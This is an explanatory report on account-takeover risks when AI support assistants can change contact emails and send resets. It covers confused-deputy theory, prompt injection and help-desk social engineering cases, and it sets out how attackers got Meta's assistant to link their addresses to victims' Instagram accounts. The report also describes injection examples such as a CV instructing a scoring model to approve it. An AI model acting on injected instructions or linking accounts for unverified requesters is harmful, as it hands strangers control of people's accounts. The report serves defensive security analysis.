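# Account-takeover risks from giving AI assistants privileged access to corporate accounts

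## Accounts, permissions and AI assistants: the basics

An AI assistant is a language model connected to software tools, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. A company can let its support assistant look up orders, pay refunds and send password-reset links without staff involvement. Some of these actions require privileged access, which is permission to do things an ordinary user cannot, such as changing another person's login details. Anyone who can steer or impersonate an assistant with that access may be able to use it for an account takeover, in which someone other than the rightful holder gains control of an account and often locks the holder out. This happened on Instagram in 2026, through Meta's support assistant.

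In a hypothetical example, an online retailer's support assistant has six tools. The assistant can look up an account, read orders, message the contact on file, change the contact email, send a password-reset link and issue a refund.

The retailer has three kinds of corporate account. It runs accounts for its customers, where they keep addresses and order histories. Its staff use accounts at work, such as a buyer's mailbox. It also holds accounts on other firms' platforms, such as a shop page on a social network, where the retailer is the customer and depends on the platform's support desk if it loses the login. The six tools touch only the customer accounts. An assistant that reads staff mail, though, can reach well beyond the mailbox because of how account recovery works.

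### Logging in, and getting back in

Authentication means establishing who is making a request. A password does this with something the user knows, and it fails when someone guesses it, steals it or tricks the user into typing it on a fake site (phishing). Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof besides the password, often a one-time code from a text message or a phone app. Attackers can phish these codes too, if they use them quickly. A passkey, a cryptographic key held on the user's device, resists phishing much better.

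A login system also needs account recovery, the procedure that restores access to someone who has lost a password or other login factor, such as a phone. Recovery is a second way into the account, and often an easier one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a login standard, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025). Its chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* forbids companies to use email as the second channel for login codes but exempts recovery codes. NIST limits the permitted recovery methods according to how strong the account's login is, and it requires companies to notify the account holder of every recovery.

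If a site accepts a password alone and resets passwords by email, anyone who controls the registered inbox can get into the account. *The 2FA Illusion*, by Wang, Arora and Reiter, tested 50 major websites between August and October 2024. Of the 49 that allowed login with a single factor, 44 (89.8%) gave access to anyone who controlled the inbox. In 2018, *Email as a Master Key*, by Li, Wang and Sun, put the share at 81.1% in a survey of 239 high-traffic sites. The samples differ too much for the two figures to show a trend, but control of the recovery email has usually meant control of the account for a long time.

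Two-factor login can protect an account less than it may seem to. Of the 50 sites, 33 offered it, and 18 of those still let anyone with access to the inbox reset the password when it was switched on. If login needs the password and a texted code $S$, the rule is $X \Leftarrow P \wedge S$ (where $\wedge$ means "and"). Substituting the reset rule gives $X \Leftarrow E \wedge S$, so an intruder with access to the inbox no longer needs to know the password but still needs the phone. If a texted code both resets the password and serves as the second factor, the rule becomes $X \Leftarrow S$, and the phone alone is enough to open an account that appears to need two factors. Wang and colleagues found such weak links on real sites.

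All of this assumes that the intruder has already broken into someone's email. An assistant that can edit account records removes that need. *Lost and Found* (Rao, 2025) defines a recovery method as an independent communication channel that the service and the user have agreed on. The retailer stores that agreement in one database field, which the assistant's tool for changing the contact email overwrites. An intruder who gets the assistant to change the address to their own and then send a reset link will receive the link and can set a new password, after which the rightful holder's password stops working. Changing the contact email is therefore a takeover-enabling action, meaning one that gives control of an account alone or in combination with other actions.

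Permission to read email can also be enough to take over an account. If the retailer's social-network page lists the buyer's work address for recovery, an assistant that reads the buyer's mail can read the page's password-reset link.

Programs usually access an account with an access token rather than a password. The token is a digital credential that lets a program act on the account within a stated scope. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) describes the rule for the common kind as "possession implies usability", meaning that whoever holds the token can do everything it permits. An attacker who copies a token from an assistant or a tool can therefore use it from somewhere else. The attacker needs neither the password nor the second factor, because the token stands in for a login that has already taken place. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists this threat separately from manipulation of the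 assistant itself. Scopes are also coarse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a scope that permits sending email does not specify to whom or for which task.

### One request, step by step

A customer logged in to the retailer's site might open the chat window and ask to change their contact email. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, describes the loop that follows. Its sample tools include ones that look up account details and issue refunds.

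1. The retailer's own program, the application, sends the message to the model along with standing instructions and a description of the six tools. Authentication belongs before this point. The application knows from the login which customer is in the chat, or it knows nothing, if the chat is open to any visitor.
2. The model returns a tool call: the name of a tool plus its arguments, here an account number and a new address. Nothing has changed yet.
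3. The application's code reads the call and runs the matching function. Here the code can compare the account number in the call with the account of the customer who logged in. That comparison is authorisation, deciding whether a person or program may do what is requested.
4. The function contacts the back-end program that keeps the customer records and presents an access token. The back-end program checks the token, can apply rules of its own, and changes the record.
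5. The result goes back to the model, which writes the customer a reply.

The model never touches the customer record itself. It writes a request, which ordinary code carries out or refuses. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a system should treat the model's output as an input to the authorisation decision, never as the decision itself. They identify six places between the model and the final service where a check could go, and find a trade-off across them. A check close to the model can use the conversation and the task, but other routes to the tools may bypass it. A check at the back end is hard to bypass, but it can often identify only the token's owner, which is the assistant. It may therefore be unable to distinguish a customer changing her own address from a stranger changing it.

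OpenAI's guide advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. The guide offers this as a way to reduce the model's work, but it is also relevant to account security. If the customer has logged in, the code can supply the account number, so the model has no opportunity to name someone else's.

### The confused deputy

A back-end check that looks only at the assistant's token repeats a mistake from the days of shared mainframes. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users ran a FORTRAN compiler that had permission to write in the system directory where it was stored, so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had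 permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could block output to any file in the system directory, but a user with legitimate access might want output there. It could block the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to add each new one to the list. The output code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy concludes that the compiler ran with both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to specify which it was using for each file.

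An assistant with its own token is in the compiler's position, and Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the condition for it exactly. Let $R$ be the set of permissions, written as pairs, so that $(a, b) \in R$ means that $a$ may access $b$. A confused deputy attack occurs when the assistant accesses a target at the request of an authenticated user and

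$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R.$$

In words: the user lacks permission for the resource, the assistant has it, and the assistant uses it on the user's behalf.

Their example is a salary database. A logged-in employee asks the workplace assistant to show all employee salaries. The employee doesn't have permission to access the HR database, but the assistant does, for administrative work, so both halves of the condition hold. If the assistant runs the query, the employee has read the database through it. Authentication worked, since the system knew who was asking, but it checked the assistant's permissions instead of the employee's. The same request from the head of HR would be legitimate, because the head of HR has permission and the first half of the condition would be false.

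The condition should be read as requiring the deputy to act as a consequence of the request. *Proof-of-Continuity* states this explicitly in nearly the same definition of the confused deputy, which it applies to Hardy's compiler. A scheduled payroll run is therefore not an attack just because an employee is logged in at the time. The target also has to be specific. No shopper has permission for the retailer's whole customer database, so if the database is the target, nearly everything useful that the assistant does would count as an attack. Siu and colleagues define permissions more finely (user A may open A's calendar but not B's), and the retailer would have to do the same, allowing a shopper to change the contact email only on her own account. The formula also assumes that the system knows who the user is. If a stranger merely claims to be the account holder and the application accepts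 it, authentication has failed before $R$ is consulted.

Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes an assistant that serves developers across a company and runs on enterprise-wide credentials. Any of those developers can use it to obtain source code that they could not open themselves. An intruder who takes over one ordinary staff account gains the assistant's access too. Neither requires a software bug. The model is also unlikely to refuse, since, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), AI developers generally do not train models to check the authority of the person giving an instruction.

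### Prompt injection

Hardy's user at least had to type the file name. A language model can also take its orders from text that no user typed.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. Siu and colleagues describe a customer-service assistant told to keep a pricing algorithm confidential, and a logged-in customer who tells it to disregard that instruction and explain the algorithm. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the text in material the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. At the retailer, an attacker could hide the text in a delivery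 note on an order, which the assistant opens with its order-reading tool.

*Delegation Without Trust* also uses "confused deputy" for an assistant misled by injected content, while Siu and colleagues reserve the term for cases where a logged-in user lacks permission. They also point out that outside material is full of harmless instructions, such as a recipe's oven temperature. So they count an instruction as indirect injection only if it comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task.

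That second requirement seems too permissive for account security. Suppose a shopper wants to change her contact email, and text planted in an order note supplies the attacker's address in place of hers. Changing the address serves the task. Siu and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a recipe page specifies which payment card to use, and call it a violation. Yet the source check in their final formula passes any action that serves the task.

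Developers have largely solved a comparable problem in older software, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the input can never run as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent. The retailer's instructions, such as a standing instruction to change email addresses only for the verified account holder, reach the model in the same sequence of tokens (fragments of text) as the customer's message and the delivery note. The model predicts the next token from everything in the sequence so far.

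Surapani and colleagues grant that training models to rank some instructions above others reduces how often they propose unauthorised actions. But they object that the resulting compliance is probabilistic, can't be verified against every possible input, and leaves no record of a decision for an auditor to examine. The first problem matters most when an attacker can keep trying. If an injection works one time in a hundred, an attacker with a hundred independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). A line of code that compares two account numbers, by contrast, gives the same answer however often the attacker tries.

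Measured rates can be far higher than one in a hundred. When Goel planted instructions in files that a test agent had to read, the agent behaved unsafely in nine of ten runs. Ten runs on GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since superseded, are weak evidence of today's rate. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent such attacks, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". On that view, a successful injection can do whatever damage an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. At the retailer, a stranger could change the contact email on any customer's account and then send the reset link, unless ordinary code outside the model limits which accounts a conversation can reach.

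## Account takeovers through human support staff and staff tools

Attackers have long taken over accounts by changing the contact email and then sending a reset link. Before companies gave AI assistants the tools to do this, attackers got support staff to use them by deceiving the staff (social engineering) or paying them. Other attackers stole a staff login and used the tools themselves.

### Resets over the phone

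In August 2012 attackers who wanted the Twitter name @mat took it from Mat Honan, a senior writer at *Wired*, without attacking Twitter. Honan described their method in ProPublica's *MuckReads Podcast The Story Behind an Epic Hacking*. His Twitter profile linked to his website, which listed his Gmail address, and Google's recovery page showed that the backup for that address was an Apple account. Apple's phone support would reset an account's password for a caller who knew its email address, the billing address and the last four digits of a credit card.

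The attackers still needed the four digits, which Amazon's support desk helped them get. According to Good Morning America, a caller could claim to have lost access to an Amazon account, give a name, a billing address and a card number, and have Amazon send the account details to a new email address. The card could be one the caller had added in an earlier call. Once inside the account, the attackers could see part of Honan's real card number.

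Honan found that the first call to Apple came at 4:33 p.m., and the attackers were deleting his account minutes later. They erased his iPhone, iPad and MacBook, according to The Register's *Amazon exploited by hacker in scribe's epic Apple iCloud pwn* (2012). In an interview with the US broadcaster NPR, carried by Alabama Public Radio (2012), Honan said he had lost a year and a half of photographs of his daughter. The attackers also posted from the Twitter account of Gizmodo, a technology blog where Honan used to work, because he had linked it to his own account and nobody had removed the link.

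Reporters at *Wired* repeated the trick several times before Amazon closed the gap and Apple suspended password resets by phone, so one careless agent doesn't explain it. The trick worked because Amazon showed the four digits to anyone who got into the account, and Apple accepted them as proof of identity. A reviewer who looked at only one company's procedure could easily have missed the problem.

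The household products company Clorox says its outsourced help desk ignored a sound procedure. In August 2023, an intruder phoned the desk, which the contractor Cognizant ran, and posed as an employee. Clorox sued Cognizant in July 2025. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) describes partial call transcripts from the suit, including one in which the caller claims to have no password and the agent offers to provide it. According to Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification*, Cognizant was supposed to verify callers through Clorox's own identity system and notify the relevant people after any reset. CISO2CISO reports that the suit also alleges the attackers called back several times the same day to have one employee's multi-factor authentication reset, and that the agents never questioned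 the repeated requests.

Clorox puts its losses at $380 million. Business Today's *Clorox blames Cognizant for cyberattack, sues for $380M over alleged password reset* (2025) attributes more than $49 million of this to repairs and hundreds of millions to revenue lost through disrupted shipments and empty shelves. A Cognizant spokesman responds in CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication* that Clorox hired the company for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it reasonably performed, and that Clorox's own security was inept. In March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit continue, according to Atkins (2026) in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*. The judge did not decide whether Clorox's account of the calls is true.

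A month after the Clorox calls, attackers brought down much of the casino company MGM Resorts. David Bradbury, security chief at Okta, whose software many companies use for staff logins, said the attack began when the hackers tricked an IT help desk, according to The Star's *MGM Resorts hackers broke in after tricking IT service desk* (2023). Kolide's *What Everyone Got Wrong About the MGM Hack* cites a former MGM employee who told Bloomberg that a caller needed only a name, an employee number and a date of birth to get a password reset. The company notified the real employee, who saw the notice within minutes and reported it, but the attackers were already in, according to Card Player's *New Report Offers Insight On MGM Casino Hackers*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation.

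MGM Resorts International (2023) told investors that the attack would cut its operating earnings by about $100 million, on top of less than $10 million in one-time expenses. The attackers also took customers' personal details, including some passport and Social Security numbers.

Okta had described such calls shortly before in *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023). Callers persuaded service desks to remove every second factor from the accounts of top administrators. Some callers seem to have already had the administrators' passwords, so only the second factor was keeping them out. They used the administrators' accounts to give other accounts more privileges, reset other administrators' logins, and connect their own login service, which let them enter the company's applications as any employee. Okta's advice included verifying callers visually and preventing ordinary help-desk staff from resetting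 administrators' logins.

The 2025 attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer probably followed the same pattern. *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group* (Krebs, 2025) links it to a loose criminal group that often poses as employees or contractors to get access from IT help desks. British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over that attack and others on Harrods and the Co-op. US prosecutors accuse the group of 120 intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025, with at least $115 million in ransom payments (Krebs, 2026, *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*). Those figures cover all the group's methods, not just help-desk calls.

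### Staff tools that open any account

In July 2020, callers posing as Twitter's help desk told employees that they were following up a problem with the company's remote-access software, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) report quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *NYDFS Issues Report on Twitter Hack*. Four employees gave up their login details. According to *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial* (Cooley, 2020), the employees typed their details into a fake site, the attackers entered them on the real one, and some employees then answered the resulting login requests, which let the attackers past multi-factor authentication.

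Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) explains that not all of the employees the attackers first reached had permission to manage accounts. The attackers used these employees' logins to study Twitter's internal processes, which helped them identify colleagues who did have that permission.

The attackers used the support tool to take over accounts by changing the email on file to one of their own, switching off two-factor login and requesting a password reset. In SecurityWeek's *Twitter Says Hackers Targeted 130 Accounts in Recent Attack*, the holder of one hijacked account described these steps and added that Twitter did not notify the owner when an employee changed the address. Days before the takeovers, people were offering to change the email on any Twitter account for $250.

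The attackers targeted 130 accounts, posted from 45, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the data of seven. They used the accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and others to promise to double any bitcoin people sent, and collected over $118,000. That was little money for such access, and the DFS was more worried about how someone could use the access during an election. Its investigators found weak access controls and monitoring, and noted that Twitter had gone seven months without a chief information security officer.

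Twitter said it strictly limited access to these tools, but two former employees said more than a thousand employees and contractors could change account settings and hand control to someone else (Menn, Paul and Satter, 2020, *Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid*). A whistleblower later put a similar group at about 4,000, according to IAPP's *New claims allege more Twitter privacy issues* (2023). Edward Amoroso, a former security chief at AT&T, told Menn and colleagues that Twitter should have split up these powers and required more than one person to approve the most sensitive changes. The former employees said Twitter had improved its logs, but logs can stop an attack only if someone is watching them or they trigger an alarm.

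Meta had an internal account-recovery channel called Oops (Online Operations), meant for employees helping people they knew, such as a relative who had lost a password. According to Techzine's *Meta fires employees for accepting bribes and hacking accounts*, the employee entered the email address to link to the account and then answered questions about the request. Contract security guards at Meta's offices could also use Oops. According to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed in SecurityInfoWatch's *WSJ report* (2022), Meta had fired or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors in a year for improperly taking over accounts, and outside hackers had allegedly paid some of them thousands of dollars. Two former guards whom Meta accused denied wrongdoing, and each described about 20 resets for friends, family or people they trusted.

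Some of the demand came from locked-out Meta users who had few ways to reach the company, so they paid middlemen who claimed to know someone inside. TheWrap's *Meta Fired More Than 2 Dozen Workers for Taking Over Customer Accounts* reports that Oops handled about 50,270 tasks in 2020, up from 22,000 three years earlier. With around 137 tasks a day, an improper request would have been hard to spot.

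Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in 2025 that criminals had bribed support agents to copy customer records, then used the records to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into sending them money. The agents needed only read access. The retailer's assistant has the same kind of access through its tools for looking up accounts and reading orders. Those tools may seem harmless compared with the one that changes an email address.

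| Case | Whom the attackers deceived or paid | Permission used | Missing check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mat Honan, 2012 | Amazon and Apple phone support | Sending account details to a new email; resetting a password | Proof of identity that a stranger could not easily obtain | Erased devices and lost family photographs |
| Twitter, 2020 | Four employees, through fake IT calls | Changing emails and switching off two-factor login | A second approver; notice to the owner | Over $118,000 stolen from the public; 130 accounts targeted |
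| Meta, reported 2022 | Employees and contractors, allegedly with bribes | Linking a new email to an account | Confirmation from the account's owner | Hijacked accounts; over two dozen people fired or disciplined |
| Clorox, 2023 (as alleged) | Cognizant's help-desk agents | Resetting passwords and second factors | The identity check that Clorox required | $380 million claimed |
| MGM Resorts, 2023 | IT help desk | Resetting a staff login | Proof beyond basic personal details | About $100 million in earnings; stolen customer data |
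| Marks & Spencer, 2025 (inferred from the group's usual method) | IT help desk | Resetting a staff login | Proof of the caller's identity | Data theft and extortion |
| Coinbase, 2025 | Support agents, with bribes | Reading customer records | A block on opening records without a work reason | Stolen customer data, used for fraud |

### Why the same attack kept working

Most of these attackers went around the login. Suppose an account requires a password $P$ and a texted code $S$, and let $H$ stand for whatever satisfies the help desk. The rule for getting in is then

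$$X \Leftarrow (P \wedge S) \vee H$$

where $\vee$ means "or". At MGM, if the former employee is right, $H$ was a name, an employee number and a date of birth. Replacing the password and code with a passkey would have strengthened the first half of the rule and left $H$ as easy as before. Honan made the same point about his own case: two-factor login would have protected his Google account, but it would have done nothing to stop Apple from resetting the other one.

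Too many people also held the same power. Twitter's attackers could get in by fooling any one of a thousand people. Twitter had already restricted access to national leaders' accounts after an employee briefly deleted Donald Trump's in 2017. Menn and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the attackers hijacked Joe Biden's account but not Trump's. This is only one comparison, and the attackers may not have tried to hijack Trump's account, but the result is what we would expect if limiting access works.

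Help desks also have a reason to approve reset requests. An employee who can't log in can't work and will complain if she is kept waiting, whereas a wrongly granted reset may go unnoticed for hours. Managers who reward agents for short calls add to this pressure. Such pressure would fit the Clorox transcripts well, although they alone can't show whether the agents were hurrying, badly trained or just trusting.

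Notices to the account holder did little to prevent these takeovers. Twitter didn't send one for the email change, and Cognizant allegedly skipped the notices that Clorox required. MGM's employee received his and acted on it at once, but it came too late. A notice can prevent a takeover only if the reset is delayed long enough for the account holder to object.

### Would a human agent have refused?

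A human support worker would not necessarily stop an attack that an AI assistant lets through. In Instagram's 2026 takeovers, Meta's assistant linked new email addresses to other people's accounts on request. Meta's own staff had allegedly been doing the same thing for money through Oops, an internal tool. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security (2026) that AI bots are as eager to help as human support employees and as easy to persuade or trick.

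The earlier cases refute the strong form of the claim. They also show that human judgement can fail at different points. Honan's attackers succeeded because the companies accepted weak proof of identity, so even an agent who followed the procedure would have let them in. At Clorox, if the suit is accurate, the procedure was adequate but the agents didn't follow it. At Twitter, the attackers operated the support tool themselves, so nobody in support decided on the individual changes.

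Human staff may still stop such attacks more often than AI assistants do, but the known cases can't settle this because nearly all of them are successful attacks. When a help desk refuses a suspicious caller, the attempt rarely ends up in court or in the news, so these cases don't show what share of attempts fails. A fair test would send the same impostors with the same stories to a company's human agents and its assistant, both working under the same rules, and count how many accounts each gave away. It would also count how many genuine customers each turned away, because a desk that refused everyone would prevent these takeovers but help no customers.

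Employees can be bribed with bitcoin or coerced by threats against their families, but an assistant can't. The group behind the MGM attack has texted employees threats of violence to get their logins, and told one that a gunman would shoot his wife, according to Card Player's retelling of the Journal's investigation. Replacing a thousand staff logins with one assistant could also leave attackers fewer people to phish. The gain is smaller, however, if the company keeps the old staff tools running alongside the assistant, or if many employees can edit the assistant's instructions or copy its access token.

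### What changes with an assistant

The plainest difference between human agents and an AI assistant is scale. A fraudulent phone call occupies both the attacker and an agent until it ends, and a desk with 20 agents can take only 20 calls at a time. An assistant can hold thousands of conversations at once, and an attacker can use a program to carry on the other side. Unless the retailer sets a limit, it could lose accounts as fast as its servers can change email addresses.

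The assistant is also available at all hours. If it can change an account's contact email, an attacker can request the change at a time when the security team is asleep and the account's owner is unlikely to see a notice, such as three on a Sunday morning. Companies with overnight support staff already have this risk, but it may be new to a smaller retailer.

Human support agents vary in experience and mood, so a story that fools one may not fool the next, though a caller who meets a careful agent can hang up and try another. Every conversation with the assistant reaches the same model with the same instructions and tools. Its replies can vary, so a trick may not work every time, but the success rate an attacker finds on a test account will probably hold for similar accounts until the company changes something. Attackers can also publish the trick, and strangers can then use it without any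 skill at talking to people. However, the company can correct every future conversation with one code change, which is much quicker than retraining a help desk.

Finally, the assistant has no colleagues who might grow suspicious, whereas people at a support desk overhear each other and compare odd calls. Even weak suspicion adds up over many calls. If, for illustration, each fraudulent call independently has a 2% chance of making an agent uneasy enough to report it, the chance that an attacker gets through 100 calls without a report is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. That chance is 100% with an assistant that handles each chat separately, has no memory of the others and cannot raise an alarm.

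Clorox's allegations are a reason not to rely on this too much, since its support agents allegedly reset one employee's login repeatedly in a day without asking why. Calls about the same employee are also not independent if each agent assumes that a colleague has already checked. In both cases, a company can have ordinary code count the resets instead of leaving detection to chance. At the retailer, that code could hold an account's second contact-email change within a day for human review, and stop all such changes if the total suddenly rose far above normal.

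## The 2026 Instagram takeovers through Meta's support assistant

In spring 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by giving Meta's support assistant an email address they controlled and resetting the passwords through that address. Attackers used much the same steps against Twitter in 2020, but they first had to steal a staff login, while the Instagram attackers only had to open a chat with the assistant.

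### What Meta promised

Meta had good reason to want a better way of helping people who had lost their accounts. In *Isgur v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), a proposed class action, Sara Isgur says that hackers took her Facebook account in June 2023 and that Meta's automated recovery was useless to her because the hackers had already changed the account's email address and phone number. She wrote to Meta's headquarters and got no answer. Her lawyers blame layoffs in customer support and point out that New York's attorney general received 73 complaints about account takeovers in 2019 and 783 in 2023.

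These are one side's allegations, and they predate the Instagram takeovers. But they show why a recovery tool might accept an email address that isn't on file. A reset link sent to the address on Isgur's account would have gone to the hacker.

In December 2025, Meta conceded in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* that support "hasn't always met expectations" and announced a test of an AI support assistant, starting on Facebook. Meta said that its systems had become better at recognising users' familiar devices and locations, and that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada had risen that year by more than 30% in relative terms. Meta gave no starting rate, so a 30% relative rise could mean going from 40% to 52% or from 10% to 13%. It credited the rise to a set of changes to account recovery, so the figure is weak evidence of the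 effect of the assistant, which was still in testing.

The wider rollout came on 19 March 2026. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would resolve account problems "from start to finish" and typically respond in under five seconds. Meta listed password resets among the actions the assistant could take on Facebook and, "in the future", on Instagram. But it also said it had begun offering the assistant to people who needed help logging in to either service, starting with select cases in the US and Canada. Meta's *Customer support* page also advertises help with changing contact information.

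Meta's March announcement includes a promise of "rigorously testing each of these AI systems", but the promise appears in a passage about AI that looks for banned content, so it may not cover the support assistant. In the same passage, Meta said that people would keep a key role in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. It did not mention decisions about restoring someone's access to an account.

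### How the attackers took over an account

Pro-Iran hackers posted a video of the method on Telegram. Krebs on Security and 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first news report of the takeovers, describe the following steps.

1. The attacker connected through a VPN, a service that can make an internet connection appear to come from another place, and picked a location in or near the victim's home town.
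2. The attacker requested a password reset for the victim's account and chose to chat with the assistant.
3. In the chat, the attacker gave the victim's username and asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address.
4. The assistant sent a one-time code to the new address.
5. The attacker used the code to set a new password.

The VPN mattered because the assistant apparently relied on the account holder's location, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). The VPN may also have helped the attackers avoid Meta's other defences, because a login that seems to come from the victim's town doesn't show up as a new location. In March, Meta had publicised AI that stopped a takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile.

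The one-time code looks like a security check, but it proved only that the attacker could read mail at the new address. Let $e$ be the address that someone supplies and $F(a)$ the set of addresses on file for account $a$. A safe reset by email requires that

$$\text{the requester can read mail at } e \quad \wedge \quad e \in F(a).$$

The code establishes the first condition. Without the second, a stranger can satisfy the rule with any working inbox.

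Early reports disagreed about whether multi-factor authentication stopped the attack. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that the attackers bypassed it. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote that changing the email address let the attackers complete multi-factor authentication. But the hackers who released the video told their followers that the method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, and Meta later told state authorities the same. The hackers had no obvious reason to understate what they could do, so their agreement with Meta is fairly strong evidence that multi-factor authentication stopped the attack. Tangermann may have mistaken the code sent to the new address for a second login factor.

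Engadget corrected its report on 10 June to say that attackers had used password resets to target accounts protected by two-factor authentication but had not got into them. Even a code by text message, the weakest option Instagram offers, would probably have kept the attackers out, according to Krebs on Security. A completed reset would still have made the owner's old password stop working.

The best-known victim was the Obama White House account, which had been dormant since 2017. The attackers used it to post messages deriding Donald Trump and claiming that the White House was under Shiite control. They also took over the account of a senior US Space Force official and posted messages comparing the war in Iran to Vietnam. Other victims included the beauty retailer Sephora and, according to MacRumors (2026), the developer Albert Renshaw, who owned the username @albert.

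Renshaw's case resembles Mat Honan's in 2012 in that both had short usernames. Names like @albert and @mat can sell for six-figure sums, The Decoder reported, and attackers were reselling them on Telegram within minutes. Resale probably motivated more of the takeovers than political posting did, although the political posts got the attention.

### How many accounts, and since when

Meta reported that the breach affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The company dated the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. That averages about 450 a day over 45 days, counting both dates, though the pace was probably far from even because instructions for taking over accounts spread widely only at the end.

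*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reported higher numbers from internal Meta documents that the New York Times had seen. According to the documents, the attack affected roughly 34,000 accounts. Attackers breached 20,000 of them and changed the usernames of more than 3,500.

The two totals may be consistent. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta says it counted users whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor login, and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered. If Meta used the same definition for Maine, the 20,225 are the 20,000 breached accounts in the internal documents. The other 14,000 or so could then be accounts for which the attacker got a reset link or changed the password but could not log in. This is an inference, because Isaac and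 Tan do not say what Meta meant by "affected".

*Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) puts the number of people affected at "at least" 20,225. Meta described its Nebraska figure of 37 as an upper bound because the accounts' real owners may have requested some of the resets. The national figure is presumably an upper bound for the same reason, but only among the accounts that Meta identified.

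It is also unclear whether all 20,225 affected users were in the United States, although ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) assumes they were. The Maine form asks for the total number of people affected, without limiting it to one country. Maine and Nebraska together have about 3.4 million inhabitants and had 67 affected users, or about 20 per million. At that rate, the whole country would have had about 6,700, a third of the total. All 20,225 could still have been in the United States, since the two states are small and may have few of the celebrities and businesses that attackers wanted, and since Meta had so far announced the login help only for the US and Canada. But it seems more likely that the total includes other countries.

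The dates are harder to pin down than the totals.

| Date | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2026 | Meta rolls out the assistant | Meta |
| March | Telegram users are already discussing the flaw | Engadget, citing 404 Media |
| 17 April | The breach begins, by Meta's reckoning | Maine Attorney General |
| 31 May | Instructions spread across several Telegram channels | Krebs on Security |
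| 31 May | Meta discovers the flaw and disables the tool | Meta |
| 1 June | The first news report appears, and Meta announces that it has resolved the issue | 404 Media; Engadget |
| 5 June | Meta writes to state attorneys general | Meta |
| 19 June | Date Meta gives for notifying users | Maine Attorney General |

Isaac and Tan date the hackers' discovery of the flaw to May, but a photo caption in the same article dates it to March. The simplest explanation is that a few people knew of the flaw in March, someone was using it by mid-April, and word of it spread at the end of May. Meta's date of 17 April may mark the earliest misuse in its records, and earlier attempts may have failed or left no trace. Or the Telegram users in March may have been discussing a different trick, or boasting.

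Meta found the flaw on the day that instructions for exploiting it were spreading on Telegram. It seems to have learned of the problem from the publicity, though it did not explain in its letter how it found the flaw. By then, fraudulent resets had been happening for about six weeks, apparently without leading Meta to shut down the tool.

### What caused it

Meta told the states that "the tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended". It blamed a bug in "a separate code path", which meant the system did not check that the email address someone supplied matched the one on the account, and sent the reset link to the new address instead of rejecting the request. *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the same wording from the letter to Maine. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told the New York Times that some back-end checks had failed and that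 "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

Meta's explanation fits the attackers' success in the video without a clever story or a hidden instruction, since they would have needed neither if nothing behind the chat was checking the email address. If Meta is right, an ordinary web form connected to the same code would have given away accounts just as easily, with no language model involved. Asking a locked-out user for an email address is fine if the tool then compares the answer with the address on file.

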